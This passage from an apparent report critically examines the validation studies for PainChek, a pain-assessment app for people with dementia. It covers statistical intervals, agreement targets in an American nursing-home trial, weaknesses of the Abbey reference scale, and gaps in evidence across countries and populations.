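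The calculation treats the 302 pairs of assessments as independent, although they came from only 22 people, and gives a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.85 for the correlation. If repeated assessments of the same resident added no information, the interval would be 0.60 to 0.92. The correct interval lies between these two. All but one of the residents were White British. The study also excluded people with Parkinson's disease, so it can't show whether the app works for them.

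*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) tested PainChek on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. These patients were more diverse, and 14 of the 60 whose first language was known had one other than English. However, the study does not report results for those 14 separately.

PainChek scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Abbey scale at rest, but only 14% of PainChek ratings reached the app's threshold for pain. The Abbey scale put 43% of patients in one of its pain categories at rest, and another scale, PAINAD, put 40% above its cut-off. Two tools can correlate highly because they rank people similarly, even if one has a stricter threshold.

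The relation between PainChek and Abbey scores may also change with the setting. At rest, the average PainChek score was 5.9 and the average Abbey score was 3.2 in the care home, compared with 3.6 and 2.6 in the hospitals. The care home residents had more severe dementia, and hospital staff may not know a patient well enough to answer some of the app's questions. The relation could also differ between countries if staff have different training or spend less time with each resident.

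#### The American trial

The American trial came closest to the design a validation needs. It took place in five nursing homes, four in Iowa and one in New York, and its main analysis covered 103 people with moderate to severe dementia. One rater used the app and another used the Abbey scale to assess each person weekly, up to ten times, without seeing each other's results. The company had set a target for each pain level in advance and calculated agreement by resident. PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* reports the results.

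| Abbey category | Agreement | 95% interval | Target | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% | 88.7% to 96.8% | Lower end of interval above 85% | Yes |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0% to 76.1% | Lower end of interval above 73% | No |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4% to 86.8% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7% to 100% | Estimate above 73% | Yes |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet because they didn't take uncertainty into account. If the lower end of the uncertainty interval had been required to meet the target at every level, only "no pain" would have passed. When PainChek counted assessments instead of residents, agreement was above 70% at every level, including mild pain. Few residents had severe pain, and the company warns that the app's ability to assess it is uncertain.

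The reference, the Abbey scale, was weak too. On repeated assessments, its reliability coefficient was 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the app, where 1 is perfect. Two assessments with the app put the same person in the same category 67% of the time. Disagreement between the tools could therefore come from either one. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a review of pain scales, also found the evidence on the Abbey scale's validity across cultures inadequate. Even close agreement between the two tools in a new country would not show that they measure pain as well there as in Australia.

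According to PainChek, age, sex, race and ethnicity did not affect the results, and published research supports the view that the main facial signs of pain are the same across racial groups. But the sample of 103 people was less diverse than the US population and too small to rule out moderate differences between groups. People of different races in Iowa and New York also live in much more similar surroundings than people in Iowa and Malaysia.

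PainChek states that the app meets regulatory standards in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Singapore, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, in addition to its US authorisation. The trials described here all took place in English-speaking countries. To support a claim that the app works equally well in Malaysia or Spain, researchers would need to repeat the American trial's method there, with local staff as raters and enough people who speak each language.

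The FDA requires some of this for pain software of this type. Suppliers have to test the software on the intended patients in realistic conditions, measure its accuracy and the consistency of repeated results, and describe the people whose data trained the algorithm. They also have to name the groups for whom it may work less well or has not been validated, and tell staff not to rely on the score alone. A buyer could ask a supplier of emotion recognition software for the same information, broken down by country and age.

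A widely used tool still needs validation. *Pain in people with dementia* analysed 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Without an independent rating of the same moments, it is impossible to tell how many of the scores were right.
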